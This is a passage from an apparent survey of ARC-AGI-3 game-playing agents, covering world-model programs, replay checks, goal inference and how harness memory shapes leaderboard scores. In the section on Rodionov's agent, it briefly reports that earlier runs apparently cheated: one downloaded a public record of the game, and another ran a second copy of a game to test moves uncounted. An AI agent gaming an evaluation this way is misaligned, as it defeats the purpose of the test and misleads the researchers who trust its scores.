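StochasticGoose's idea is still useful for filtering out actions that do nothing. Reki, an agent in which a language model picks the actions, stops clicking on a type of object for the rest of the level if clicking on it has never changed anything. Reki came second in the first round of the 2026 ARC Prize competition (ARC Prize, 2026). Tufa Labs won the round with a language model that writes and runs Python code.

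### Sensi: guesses and facts in English

Arjmandi formulated dual discovery for an agent called Sensi. Version 1 calls a language model, ChatGPT 5.1, twice per turn. In the first call the model plays an Observer, which receives the last two frames, the last action and a description of what changed. The Observer keeps a list of guesses and a list of things it has figured out. In the second call the model plays an Actor, which receives the lists but not the screen. The Actor chooses one action and labels it as a guess or an informed choice.

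Version 1 finished the first two levels of ls20 but failed at the third, where it stopped updating its lists and repeated single actions for more than 100 turns. The graph search also finished the first two levels in all five of its runs and failed at the third. Arjmandi gives version 1's number of actions only as "variable", so the result doesn't show whether written guesses made the agent more efficient.

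Arjmandi lists 15 facts that version 1 collected on the first level, and considers them accurate. Some are plausible, such as that every action uses a unit of energy. But the last, "Collecting all stars completes the level", is not how a player wins ls20. The "star" may have been the white plus-shaped tile that turns the key. Aioanei and colleagues recorded a similar mistake by a different language model, which treated the plus as collected and only later detected that it was still there.

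An agent with a false belief like this can still win the first level. It will step on the plus to collect it, which turns the key the one time level 1 requires, and it can then win by walking to the goal. Arjmandi also reports that the Actor consistently chose the winning actions when given the same list of facts. This shows that the list was good enough to repeat a win, but some of the listed facts could still have been false.

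Version 2 adds a fixed list of three things to learn, in this order: what each action does, how actions affect the player's energy, and how to win. The list gives the agent a hint, since a newcomer wouldn't know that the game involves energy. Version 2 uses Gemini 3.1 Pro and makes up to five calls per turn:

1. One call compares images of the last two frames and describes the changes.
2. When the agent starts on a new item, another call writes a marking scheme for it.
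3. A judge uses the scheme to score the agent's understanding from 1 to 10.
4. The Observer updates its lists, with the help of the judge's comments.
5. The Actor chooses an action that should help to decide between the Observer's guesses.

A score of 8 completes the item. The agent then treats everything the Observer has figured out as established fact and moves on. Version 2 completed all three items in about 32 actions and won no levels. The two versions used different language models, so, as Arjmandi acknowledges, the drop from two levels to none doesn't show that the list did harm.

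### The claimed gain in efficiency

Arjmandi's main numerical claim is that version 2 is 50 to 94 times as efficient as Agentica, a system from the company Symbolica. This range is the 1,600 to 3,000 actions that Agentica reportedly needs to build a working model of a game, divided by 32.

Version 2 took 32 actions to satisfy its own judge. Arjmandi states that what it had learned by then was wrong, but argues that the speed of learning is what matters. But the number of actions doesn't measure speed of learning. If the judge approved every item after one action, version 2 would complete the list in three actions, and the same formula would give a gain of 533 to 1,000 times. A meaningful comparison would count the actions each system needs to win a level or to predict what its actions will do. Version 2 never won a level, so its number of actions per win is undefined.

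The figures for Agentica are also doubtful. Arjmandi took them from reports and didn't run the two systems under the same conditions. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Agentica finishing 113 of 182 public levels and seven of the 25 games. Agentica won one game in 118 actions and another in 123. The range of 1,600 to 3,000 may come from an earlier version or from harder games, but it's a poor summary of what Agentica could do by March 2026.

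### How a misread frame becomes a fact

Arjmandi traces version 2's failure to the call that compares frames, in which Gemini often misread the small images. It might report that an object had shifted right when the player had moved left, or describe the energy display as a decorative border.

Suppose pressing the third key moves the player left, but the comparison reports a move to the right. The Observer records that the key moves the player right. The judge finds an entry for every key and no contradictions, so it gives a high score, and the entry is accepted as a fact. When the agent later tries to reach something on its right, it presses the third key and moves away from it. If the comparison makes the same error again, the result appears to confirm the false entry. Arjmandi calls this a self-consistent hallucination cascade.

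The judge can't stop the cascade because it receives only the item, the marking scheme, the established facts and the Observer's list of things it has figured out. It doesn't get a frame or the number of levels completed, so if the same notes were true of one game and false of another, it would have no basis for scoring them differently. Its score can measure whether the notes are complete and consistent, but not whether they are true.

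Turning notes into facts makes the problem worse. The Observer can remove a contradicted entry from its own lists, but Arjmandi describes no step that turns an established fact back into a guess. In Bayesian terms, the agent gives the fact a probability of 1, and no later observation can lower it. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes an agent that avoids this by rating each entry in its memory from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed).

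Arjmandi concludes that the architecture works and that only perception needs fixing. Perception could certainly be improved, since a frame is a grid of numbers and a few lines of ordinary code could list every changed cell without error. Arjmandi suggests something similar. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also argues that performance on these games depends on perception, not planning. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game when it used a harness from Duke University, which suggests that the model could read the frames well enough. On another game, it scored 0 with and without the harness. Opus is a different model from Gemini, so its results don't show that Gemini read Sensi's images correctly.

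Better perception wouldn't be enough. Arjmandi cites version 1 as an example of what the design can do when perception works, yet its list of facts included a false winning condition. An agent can correctly see that it touched the plus, walked to the goal and won, and still be wrong about why it won.

### Written rules with real wins and losses

Wang, Wu and Xu (*Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, 2025) also had a language model write down the rules of games, but trained it on whether it won. Their agent played three small puzzles. In Minesweeper, the player uncovers safe cells and uses numbers to work out where the mines are. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban the player pushes a box onto a target. The agent knew which actions it could take but was not told the rules. Its only reward came at the end of each game, 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

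During a game, the agent describes how promising its position is, predicts the results of its two best candidate moves and picks one. After every five episodes, it compares games it won with games it lost and rewrites two documents, one with the rules (including how to win) and one with advice on strategy. Reinforcement learning on the actual results also adjusts the model's weights.

The agent's success rate reached 54 per cent in Minesweeper, 97 per cent in Frozen Lake and 84 per cent in Sokoban. An untrained copy of the model that had the true rules won only 26 per cent of its Minesweeper games. Training also made the model a better player, so this gap doesn't show that learned rules are better than true ones. A fairer test would train a model in the same way with the true rules. Comparing versions of the agent is more useful. In Minesweeper, an agent with no written rules hardly improved,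 and one that never revised its written rules improved at first and then got worse.

Some of the final rules were still wrong. The rulebook for Frozen Lake describes holes both as walls that the player can't enter and as hazards that end the game when the player falls in. The agent still won 97 per cent of its games, because either belief is a reason to avoid the holes. If the mistake had made the agent lose games, it would have had a reason to change the rule or its play. Version 2 of Sensi got no such signal from its judge, which doesn't lower the score for false notes as long as they are consistent. An internal measure of understanding can help an agent notice gaps in its notes, but only evidence from the environment can show that the notes are false.

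The puzzles were much easier than ARC-AGI-3 games. The model had very likely read about all three games before, the goal appeared as a "G", and the game displayed a message when the player hit a wall or solved it. The agent could also play each game many times. Even so, it could learn only if its attempts at a layout had different results, because the training method compares successes with failures. Wang and colleagues tried a version that chose moves without reasoning first, and its attempts at any given layout either all succeeded or all failed, which left nothing to compare. An agent that never gets past a level of an ARC-AGI-3 game has a similar problem, since all its attempts at that level fail.

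Winning is also weak evidence about why the agent won. In ls20, "I collected the plus" and "the plus turned the key" both predict that the goal will now open, so walking into the goal can't show which is right. Stepping on the plus again can show this, because the key turns a second time. In 18 human games that Aioanei and colleagues examined, nine players turned the key again before they entered the goal, though the recordings don't show why. This test takes many extra moves on the first level, because the key has four orientations and a player who has already matched it needs four more turns to match it again.

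## Agents that write the game as a program and test guesses about the goal

A false entry in Sensi's notes could survive because nothing compared it with the record of play. Code is easier to check against that record. Suppose an agent writes "the third key moves the player left" as a function that takes a frame and a key and returns the next frame. A computer can run this function on every move so far and list the moves where its prediction was wrong. The agent can also use the function to test long plans without taking any actions in the game.

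Several agents for ARC-AGI-3 write the game as a program, replay the record of past play through it, correct its errors and plan inside it. Then they act until the game does something the program didn't predict. This tests guesses about the rules very thoroughly but helps much less with the goal, because before the first win, a program that never produces a win fits the record perfectly.

### WorldCoder's two constraints

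Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, dealt with this problem by requiring the program to predict that some reward is within reach. The language model GPT-4 writes one Python function for the dynamics, $\hat T$, and another for the reward, $\hat R$. An ordinary search algorithm, rather than GPT-4, chooses the moves, using the two functions to predict where each sequence of actions would lead.

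The functions must reproduce every transition and reward that the agent has recorded. They must also be optimistic, meaning they imply that some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to a reward. R-MAX and OMLE rely on optimism too, but here it is a test that a program either passes or fails.

Suppose the agent is told to open a door with a key and has never earned a reward. A reward function that always returns zero fits the data but fails the test of optimism, so the language model has to propose a reward that the agent could reach but hasn't, such as one for touching the key. The agent goes to the key and gets no reward, which contradicts the proposal, so the language model has to write a new reward function. The wrong guess has still brought the agent to the key, which it needs to open the door.

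When a program fails either constraint, the system prompts the language model to correct it, showing the model the program and some of the transitions the program can't explain. The system keeps several candidate programs and tends to repair those that already explain most of the data, but it sometimes chooses ones it has rarely tried to repair.

Tang and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind reaches its goal within $D(K+1)$ actions. $D$ is the largest number of steps in the shortest route between any two states. $K$ is the size of the largest set of observations such that, for each observation, some candidate program gets that one wrong and the rest right. Each failed plan adds an observation whose outcome the earlier ones didn't determine. There can be at most $K$ of these, and each takes at most $D$ actions to reach. With $D = 20$ and $K = 30$, the limit is 620 actions. The proof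 assumes deterministic rules, a perfect planner and a true program among the candidates.

The bound is weak for the combination lock, where each failed attempt rules out only one code, so $K$ is more than 60 million. Writing the rules as code doesn't make such a problem easier. The method is fast when the language model generates programs close to the true one, so its speed depends on the language model's prior.

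In Sokoban, WorldCoder built a usable program from its first 50 actions, whereas deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included Sokoban, but when the model chose each move directly, it solved only about 15 per cent of basic levels, so prior exposure to the game wasn't enough to play it well. The optimism constraint made little difference in Sokoban, which gives frequent rewards. But in AlfWorld, a simulated household where reward comes only at the end of a task, the agent never earned any reward without it.

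Unlike agents in ARC-AGI-3, WorldCoder received its goal in words, even if only "win the game", and each state as a list of named objects with their positions. An object called "door" with a field called "locked" reveals a lot about both the rules and the goal.

### Rodionov's agent and a test of its parts

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) applied the method to the benchmark. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, which can read, edit and run files on a computer. It started each game with empty templates for the rules, the code that draws a state as a frame, and the planner. One helper program replayed every recorded attempt and compared the predicted frames with the real ones cell by cell. Another carried out a plan one action at a time and stopped at the first wrong prediction.

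The harness, the software around the language model, also repeatedly prompted Codex to simplify its program by replacing special cases with shared rules. Many programs fit a short record, and a simpler one is more likely to hold on the next level. The agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12 per cent with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41.29 per cent with the weaker GPT-5.4.

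Results on individual games were erratic. On ft09, a game about colouring tiles, GPT-5.4 scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.5 only 57.8. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes committed to a wrong program early and kept refining it instead of looking for a different explanation. Replay doesn't reveal this mistake as long as the wrong program fits the record.

An agent that can run any code can cheat. In earlier tests, one run of Rodionov's agent appears to have downloaded a public record of the game it was playing, and another appears to have started a second copy of a game to try out moves without having them counted. Rodionov discarded those results and closed the loopholes before the runs reported here.

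In July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of the design to find out which parts mattered. Each version added something to the one before. All four used Codex and could run code. The simplest had to keep only a written description of the game. The table gives their average scores on the 25 public games at two levels of reasoning effort.

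| Version | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 34.16 | 40.67 | 58.85 | 72.51 |
| Adds a program of the game | 33.54 | 44.72 | 51.16 | 69.70 |
| Adds prompts to simplify it | 30.60 | 53.10 | 58.35 | 73.09 |
| Adds replay checks | 39.16 | 53.72 | 65.64 | 74.78 |

The version with replay checks scored highest in every column, though it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the version with a written description. Using a program without checks often gave a lower score than using no program. With GPT-5.5, it lowered the score at both reasoning settings, perhaps because maintaining the program took effort away from playing. The choice of model and reasoning setting usually mattered more than the choice of version.

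The replay version ranked first four times, but its lead is uncertain because each version played each game only once per setting. With GPT-5.5 at the extra-high setting, it scored 4.76 on r11l, a game on which it had scored 100 with GPT-5.4. A drop that large on one game changes the average by 3.8 points, which is more than the replay version's lead at that setting. The replay version also came with ready-made templates and helper programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

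### OPINE-World: deciding what to test next

A program can fit everything the agent has seen and still leave out a mechanic the agent needs, if the agent has never triggered it. *OPINE-World* addresses this problem by representing a game in three forms.

The least formal is a set of notes in English, which can hold half-formed ideas such as "colour may matter for this object", candidate goals, and rejected explanations. The most formal is a Python program with four parts, which turn a frame into a list of objects, predict the next state, compute the reward, and plan. The reward function tests whether the level is complete. In ft09, it returns 1 when every tile has the colour that the pattern next to it specifies, and 0 otherwise. The replay check covers this function too, so a program fails if it predicts a win that didn't happen or misses one that did.

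Between the notes and the program sits a table of counts. For each type of object, each action and each local context, it records how often each kind of effect followed. If a group has $n$ observations, $C(e)$ of them show effect $e$, and the agent has seen $m$ kinds of effect in all, the estimated probability of $e$ is

$$\hat q(e) = \frac{C(e) + 1}{n + m}.$$

This is the Bayes-adaptive models' counting rule with a starting count of one, except that objects of the same type share counts.

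The games are deterministic, so mixed results mean that the agent has missed a distinction. Suppose it tries to move right ten times and succeeds six times. The uncertainty of these results is 0.98, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (every effect equally likely). If the agent separates the tries with a wall on the right from those without, the four failures fall into one group and the six successes into the other, and the average uncertainty drops to 0.59. More tries with the same results would lower it further. The system accepts a distinction only if it reduces the uncertainty enough and nearly all the results in at least one of the new groups are the same. To suggest experiments, the system also shows the agent which combinations of object and action it has rarely tried or can't yet explain.

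With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World finished 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.40 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the same model playing directly. With GPT-5.5, it finished 21 games and scored 84.27 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 playing directly. Without the table of counts, the Opus version finished 12 games and scored 58.16 per cent.

The loss came mainly from discovering fewer effects. In nine games where the two versions finished different numbers of levels, the full system saw 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Both wrote programs that covered nearly all the effects they had seen (99.9 and 96.4 per cent). In cn04, the reduced version kept trying new arrangements of pieces it already understood and never found the interaction that the level required. The suggestions don't always help. In tr87, the full system used actions to investigate an uncertainty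 that had nothing to do with winning. The table measures uncertainty about the dynamics, and an agent that doesn't know the goal can't tell which uncertainties are worth resolving.

The English notes also seem to help, but there is less evidence for this. On five games, played once each with less reasoning, the full system averaged 55.8. It averaged 37.7 when its only persistent notes were comments in its code, and 17.2 with no persistent notes. On ft09, the version with only comments did better than the full system.

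### Twin: separate tests for the rules and the goal

A player's actions provide far more evidence about the rules than about the goal. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system built around this difference. The system runs Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, which reads each frame as a table of numbers. For each game, it keeps one Python file with two functions. `step` takes a frame and an action and returns the next frame, and `goal_reached` takes a frame and returns true or false. At the start of a game, `step` returns the frame unchanged and `goal_reached` always returns false.

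Twin applies a different condition to each function. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the record of every frame $s$, action $a$ and next frame $s'$ so far. The fit condition is

$$\hat T(s, a) = s' \quad \text{for every } (s, a, s') \in \mathcal{D}.$$

The harness sends no action to the game until the program fully meets this condition. But in Rodionov's agents and OPINE-World, the language model can act before it has repaired its program.

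The reachability condition concerns the goal. Starting from the current frame $s_0$, there must be a plan of at most $H$ actions that the program expects to win:

$$s_i = \hat T(s_{i-1}, a_i) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k, \quad \hat R(s_k) = 1, \quad k \le H.$$

The reachability condition is WorldCoder's optimism with a limit on the length of the plan, but Twin doesn't require it before acting. Twin looks for a route up to eight actions long and examines at most 20,000 states. One imagined route is enough to meet this condition, whereas a single mismatch anywhere in the record breaks the fit condition.

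If the program fits the record and there is no route to a win, the missing piece is a goal. Twin then searches the program again, up to 14 actions ahead, and compares each state it could reach with the current frame. It looks for five signs of progress, in this order:

- A colour disappears from the screen.
- A new colour appears.
- At least five cells change within a small area while the rest of the screen stays the same.
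- More than a quarter of all cells change.
- Failing these, the state differs from the current frame more than any other.

For each sign, Twin keeps the strongest example, preferring one that takes fewer actions to reach. Codex then rewrites `goal_reached` to describe what is special about the top candidate. Using these signs builds in a prior that winning looks like something being used up, revealed or rearranged. The search is also limited to states that the known rules can produce, so it can't propose the winning state if winning depends on a mechanic the agent hasn't discovered.

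Twin can use the record to rule out some guesses before taking any actions to test them. When a player wins a level, the game shows the next level instead of the winning frame. The record therefore contains no winning frames, so any guessed goal that a recorded frame satisfies must be wrong. The published code enforces this check, though in the reported runs the harness only prompted Codex to apply it.

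The agent then carries out the plan one action at a time, comparing each new frame with the prediction. There are three possible outcomes:

1. The level ends, and Twin treats the goal as confirmed.
2. The agent reaches exactly the frame it was aiming for and the level continues. Twin rules out that candidate for good and tries the next.
3. The game departs from the prediction on the way. Twin keeps the candidate, repairs `step` and plans again.

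The design's most useful feature is that it separates the last two outcomes, so Twin can distinguish a wrong guess about the goal from a failure to reach the guessed state, at least as far as the screen shows. Ruling out a state permanently is riskier, because the same frame might win later if winning also depends on something the screen doesn't show.

Skoutnev and colleagues say their system differs from OPINE-World because it guesses the goal before the first win, while OPINE-World fits its goal only after completing a first level. That is partly true of a later version of OPINE-World, which appeared after Twin. That version's English notes can contain candidate goals from the start, and the language model can choose actions to test them. But its planner, which uses the program to compute a route to a goal, becomes available only after the first completed level.

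### ft09 as an example

In ft09, the player clicks on tiles to change their colours. A small three-by-three pattern in the middle of each group of tiles shows the colour that each surrounding tile must have. The level ends when all the tiles match their patterns, but the player sees no explanation of this on the screen.

The program's prediction for Twin's first click was wrong in only two cells, both in a bar along the bottom that shows how many actions remain. The program correctly predicted how the tile would change. Codex had apparently guessed from the picture alone that clicking switches a tile between two colours. Codex then added a rule for the bar, and the program matched the record again.

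Codex also guessed that the tiles should match the pattern, and when the level ended on the fourth click, Twin counted the goal as confirmed. But `goal_reached` then classified the next level's unsolved board as a win, because the function described one finished board instead of the rule for winning. Codex rewrote it to require that every tile have the colour indicated by its neighbouring pattern, and the new version rejected the unsolved board. The same rule applied in later levels, which add more colours and tiles that also change their neighbours. Twin finished the game's six levels in 80 actions, compared with a human baseline of 208.

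As with the plus in ls20, the win didn't show why the agent had won. Twin found the mistake only because the next board happened to expose it.

### Learning the rules and learning the goal in practice

Twin finished 179 of the 183 public levels and 23 of the 25 games, scoring 93.3. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 158 of those levels. Codex with the same model but without Twin's harness finished 148 levels and scored 61.1. The model playing directly scored 7.8 on the leaderboard and 13.3 in OpenAI's own run, but the leaderboard score comes from a separate evaluation with a lower reasoning setting. The fairest measure of the harness is therefore the gain from 61.1 to 93.3. That comparison removes the whole harness at once, so it doesn't separate the effects of the replay check, the planner and the search for goals.

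The programs modelled the rules well but not perfectly. During play, when the agent took an action in a frame for the first time, they predicted the next frame exactly in 79.0 per cent of cases. Skoutnev and colleagues then tested the final programs on 20,790 actions that the agent had never taken in frames it had visited, and the programs predicted 70.1 per cent of the results correctly. In wa30, the program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded moves but only 9.9 per cent of the new ones, so a program can reproduce past moves almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. The agent still won all nine levels in well under half the baseline number of actions. A wrong prediction wastes few actions because the agent stops the plan at once and learns what to repair.

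Twin had far fewer examples for learning goals than for learning dynamics. Over all 25 games, it had 11,557 examples of the dynamics, one for each action that Skoutnev and colleagues graded, and 179 examples of a win, or about one for every 65 actions.

Skoutnev and colleagues report that Twin's first goal hypothesis was right on 156 of the 179 completed levels (87.2 per cent), before it had received any reward on that level. But the program, the record and the conversation with Codex all carry over from one level to the next, so on 154 of the 179 levels Twin had already won at least once in the same game. Only the 25 opening levels test whether it can infer a goal without an earlier win in the same game. The total doesn't separate these from later levels, so all 23 wrong first guesses could in principle be on opening levels. A guess counted as right can also win a level but need rewriting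 straight afterwards, as happened in ft09.

The results look worse on a finer measure. Before each action, the harness recorded whether `goal_reached` accepted the frame that the program predicted. It accepted the frame before 646 actions, but only 138 of those actions (21.4 per cent) completed a level. It also missed 41 of the 179 level completions. In tn36, seven of the 96 wins it predicted were correct.

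The 21.4 per cent for goals can't be compared directly with the 79 per cent for frames, because only 1.5 per cent of actions end a level. A function that picked frames at random would be right 1.5 per cent of the time, so Twin's was about 14 times better than chance. A function that never predicted a win would be right about 98.5 per cent of actions but useless for planning. False alarms still cause harm, because the planner stops at the first state that `goal_reached` accepts, and a false alarm on the way cuts the plan short. In general, the program's plans for finishing a level failed most often in the games where `goal_reached` was least reliable.

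### A hidden map and two unfinished games

In bp35, the screen shows fewer than 11 of the map's 28 rows, and the exit of a level can lie far above the visible part. Twin dealt with this by looking at each place once. When a move was about to scroll the screen, the program predicted everything except the new strip, which it never learned to guess and always predicted as empty sky. After the move, Codex stored the strip in the program so that later plans could pass through that place. Twin won all nine levels in 529 actions, against a baseline of 651, and the program held 56 stored strips by the end. Storing strips works because the map doesn't change. A quantity that changes and never appears on the screen is harder to handle, since `step` receives only the current frame.

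The fourth level of sc25 has such a quantity, a hidden countdown. Twin apparently guessed that it had to do certain things in the right order, but because of the countdown it could test each order only with a real attempt. It spent 647 of its 701 actions on this level and never finished it. OPINE-World finished the same level in 32 actions. Its notes from that stage of the game do describe an order, in which the player shrinks, fires a projectile along a narrow passage to clear the way, and then moves into a dock. Codex without Twin's harness also got further than Twin, completing five levels by trial and error and scoring 44.8 on the game to Twin's 32.7, so careful modelling can be a handicap when the program can't represent something important.

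Twin failed on sp80 because it did not find the goal. It won the first five levels, and its program predicted 92.3 per cent of frames correctly, but it took 928 actions on the sixth level without winning. Even on the levels it won, `goal_reached` accepted positions one button press too early. The goal is easy to misjudge. On an earlier level, OPINE-World's agent filled all three cups on the screen, got no reward and noted that filling the cups was not the winning condition. It later finished the game with a score of 100.

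In both of Twin's failures, the agent reached its action limit, which was twice the human baseline for the whole game. With more actions it might have won these levels, though with a low score on each.

### How far the scores can be compared

Skoutnev and colleagues compare Twin's score of 93.3 with 78.4 for OPINE-World and 63.8 for a newer run of Rodionov's first agent, but the three systems used different language models. In July, Rodionov also ran updated versions of the written-description and replay agents with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Twin used, which allows a closer comparison. All runs in the table with this model used its highest reasoning setting.

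| System | Language model | Games finished (of 25) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodionov's agent of May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 58.1 |
| OPINE-World | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 78.4 |
| OPINE-World | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 84.3 |
| Codex without Twin's harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 61.1 |
| Twin | GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 | 93.3 |
| Rodionov's agent with a written description | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 96.0 |
| Rodionov's agent with replay checks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 98.8 |

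An agent required to keep only a written description scored higher than Twin, so a strong enough model can finish the public games efficiently without a required program or an enforced replay check. The agent with replay checks still scored 2.8 points more than the one without, and used 7,758 actions compared with 10,111. At a lower reasoning setting, it led by 6.6 points.

The two agents without a required program differ by 35 points, although both are Codex with the same model. Differences in the test rules probably explain part of the gap. Rodionov allowed 1,500 actions on each level, while Skoutnev and colleagues stopped a game at twice the human baseline. Ten of the 12 games that plain Codex failed to finish ended at that limit. An agent stopped while stuck on an early level never reaches the later ones, which count for more. Rodionov's harness also prompted the agent to look for overlooked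 evidence when it had lost and was making little progress. A capable coding agent may also do some of the checking unasked. Skoutnev and colleagues note that an agent in PRO-LONG, a system that requires only a searchable log, came up with replay checks by itself.

All these scores come from the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and nearly all from a single run per game. Some of the games may also have been in the language models' training data. Versions of ls20 and vc33 were public in 2025, although Skoutnev and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends in February 2026, a month before the public games appeared. Rodionov hid the games' names from the agents and still concludes only that the public set is close to saturated.

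Exact replay also depends on deterministic rules. In the tiger problem, an agent that listens twice may hear a growl from the left and then one from the right, although nothing it can observe has changed. No function from an observation and an action to the next observation can reproduce both results. Twin's fit condition would then be impossible to meet, so its harness would never let the agent act again.

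## Scores of frontier models with the rules hidden and with the rules given

Most of the scores in the previous section came from agents with specially written software, playing the 25 public games. ARC Prize's official scores for AI models come from a different set of 55 harder games. ARC Prize calls this set semi-private because it doesn't publish the games but has to send them to the AI companies' servers during a test. The best official score rose from 0.51 per cent in March 2026 to 100 per cent in November. Better models account for much of that rise, and the rest comes from software that preserves more of a model's observations and reasoning during a game.

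### From 0.51 to 100 per cent

ARC Prize's official tests now use two harnesses, and it began reporting scores for both in September. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chose to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compresses longer conversations. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the adapter relies on features of each company's own API.

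| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51 | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1 |
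| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the March figure as the verified performance at the benchmark's launch. ARC Prize's *Results* lists only each model's best score and doesn't name the harness. Fable 5.2's 97.7 almost certainly comes from the adapter, since the model scored 81.2 without it, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1 probably does too. The harness also changes the ranking. In ARC Prize's 4 December results, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter and Fable 5.2 with the Standard harness.

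When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses, and that TNW had made the same comparison itself. With the Standard harness, the score still rose eightfold in about two months, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

Even the Standard scores aren't all strictly comparable. In the spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The testers then noticed that GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only an action, leaving themselves no notes for later turns. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a new prompt, which makes it explicit that the reply will carry forward. ARC Prize didn't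 retest the six earlier models because it estimated the cost at $40,000. The old prompt may have made some of the earliest scores too low, but the change can't explain the rise from 1.5 per cent onwards. Opus 5's score may also be a little low, because a short testing window allowed testing only at the High setting and not the higher Max, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

A high score on static puzzles did not predict a high score on the games. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark that shows a few worked examples of a transformation and asks for the result on a new grid. As late as October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on the puzzles and 5.8 per cent on the games. The puzzles require a solver to find a rule, but someone else has chosen the examples and the solver knows what kind of answer counts. The gap could therefore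 reflect how much harder it is to gather one's own evidence about rules and goals, although a good part of the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol had a simpler cause.

### Losing the history between actions

OpenAI looked into Sol's low score and found two problems with how the official harness handled memory. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit within that limit, whereas the human baseline for ft09, one of the shorter games, is 208 actions.

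OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings changed. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, replaced the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it spent less time thinking before each action. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI describes the settings as successive improvements but gives a score only for both together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

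The theory of POMDPs predicts an effect of this kind, because an agent that loses its history can no longer calculate its belief. In the tiger problem, an agent that waits until it has heard two more growls from one door than from the other, but remembers only the latest growl, will listen forever. It fails even though it hears as well as an agent that succeeds and reasons correctly on each turn. An agent that is also learning the rules and the goal loses more when it forgets, because its belief covers those too.

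The forgetful agent would need only a running tally, since the difference between the two counts contains everything useful in the past growls. A summary can also replace the full history if it keeps the right information. The designer of the tiger problem knows in advance what to tally, but a newcomer to an ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't know what to keep. If the newcomer condenses fifty moves into "the third key moves the piece left", the summary may preserve its current hypotheses but omit the one time something changed colour, which might have been evidence for a goal it hadn't yet thought of.

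Some models write very good tallies. In the game wa30, one of Astra's notes read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In seven words or so it records the time, the player's position, the fact that the player is carrying nothing and the direction the player faces. Even so, Astra did far better when it didn't have to depend on such notes. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
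|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects scores with the adapter, but it matters a great deal with the Standard harness, where Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, but nobody seems to have tested this. If the model really does no private reasoning at the setting in the top row, the adapter has none to preserve, so the jump from 35.2 to 96.7 must come mostly from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

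Better memory also made the tests cheaper. On games that Astra finished with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter. The best adapter run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### One interface for every model, or each model as deployed

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface, so differences in score reflect differences between models. ARC Prize also says that the harness contains all the information needed to solve the games, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve them under those conditions. An outside observer can also read the notes, whereas the reasoning that the adapter carries forward is hidden even from the testers.

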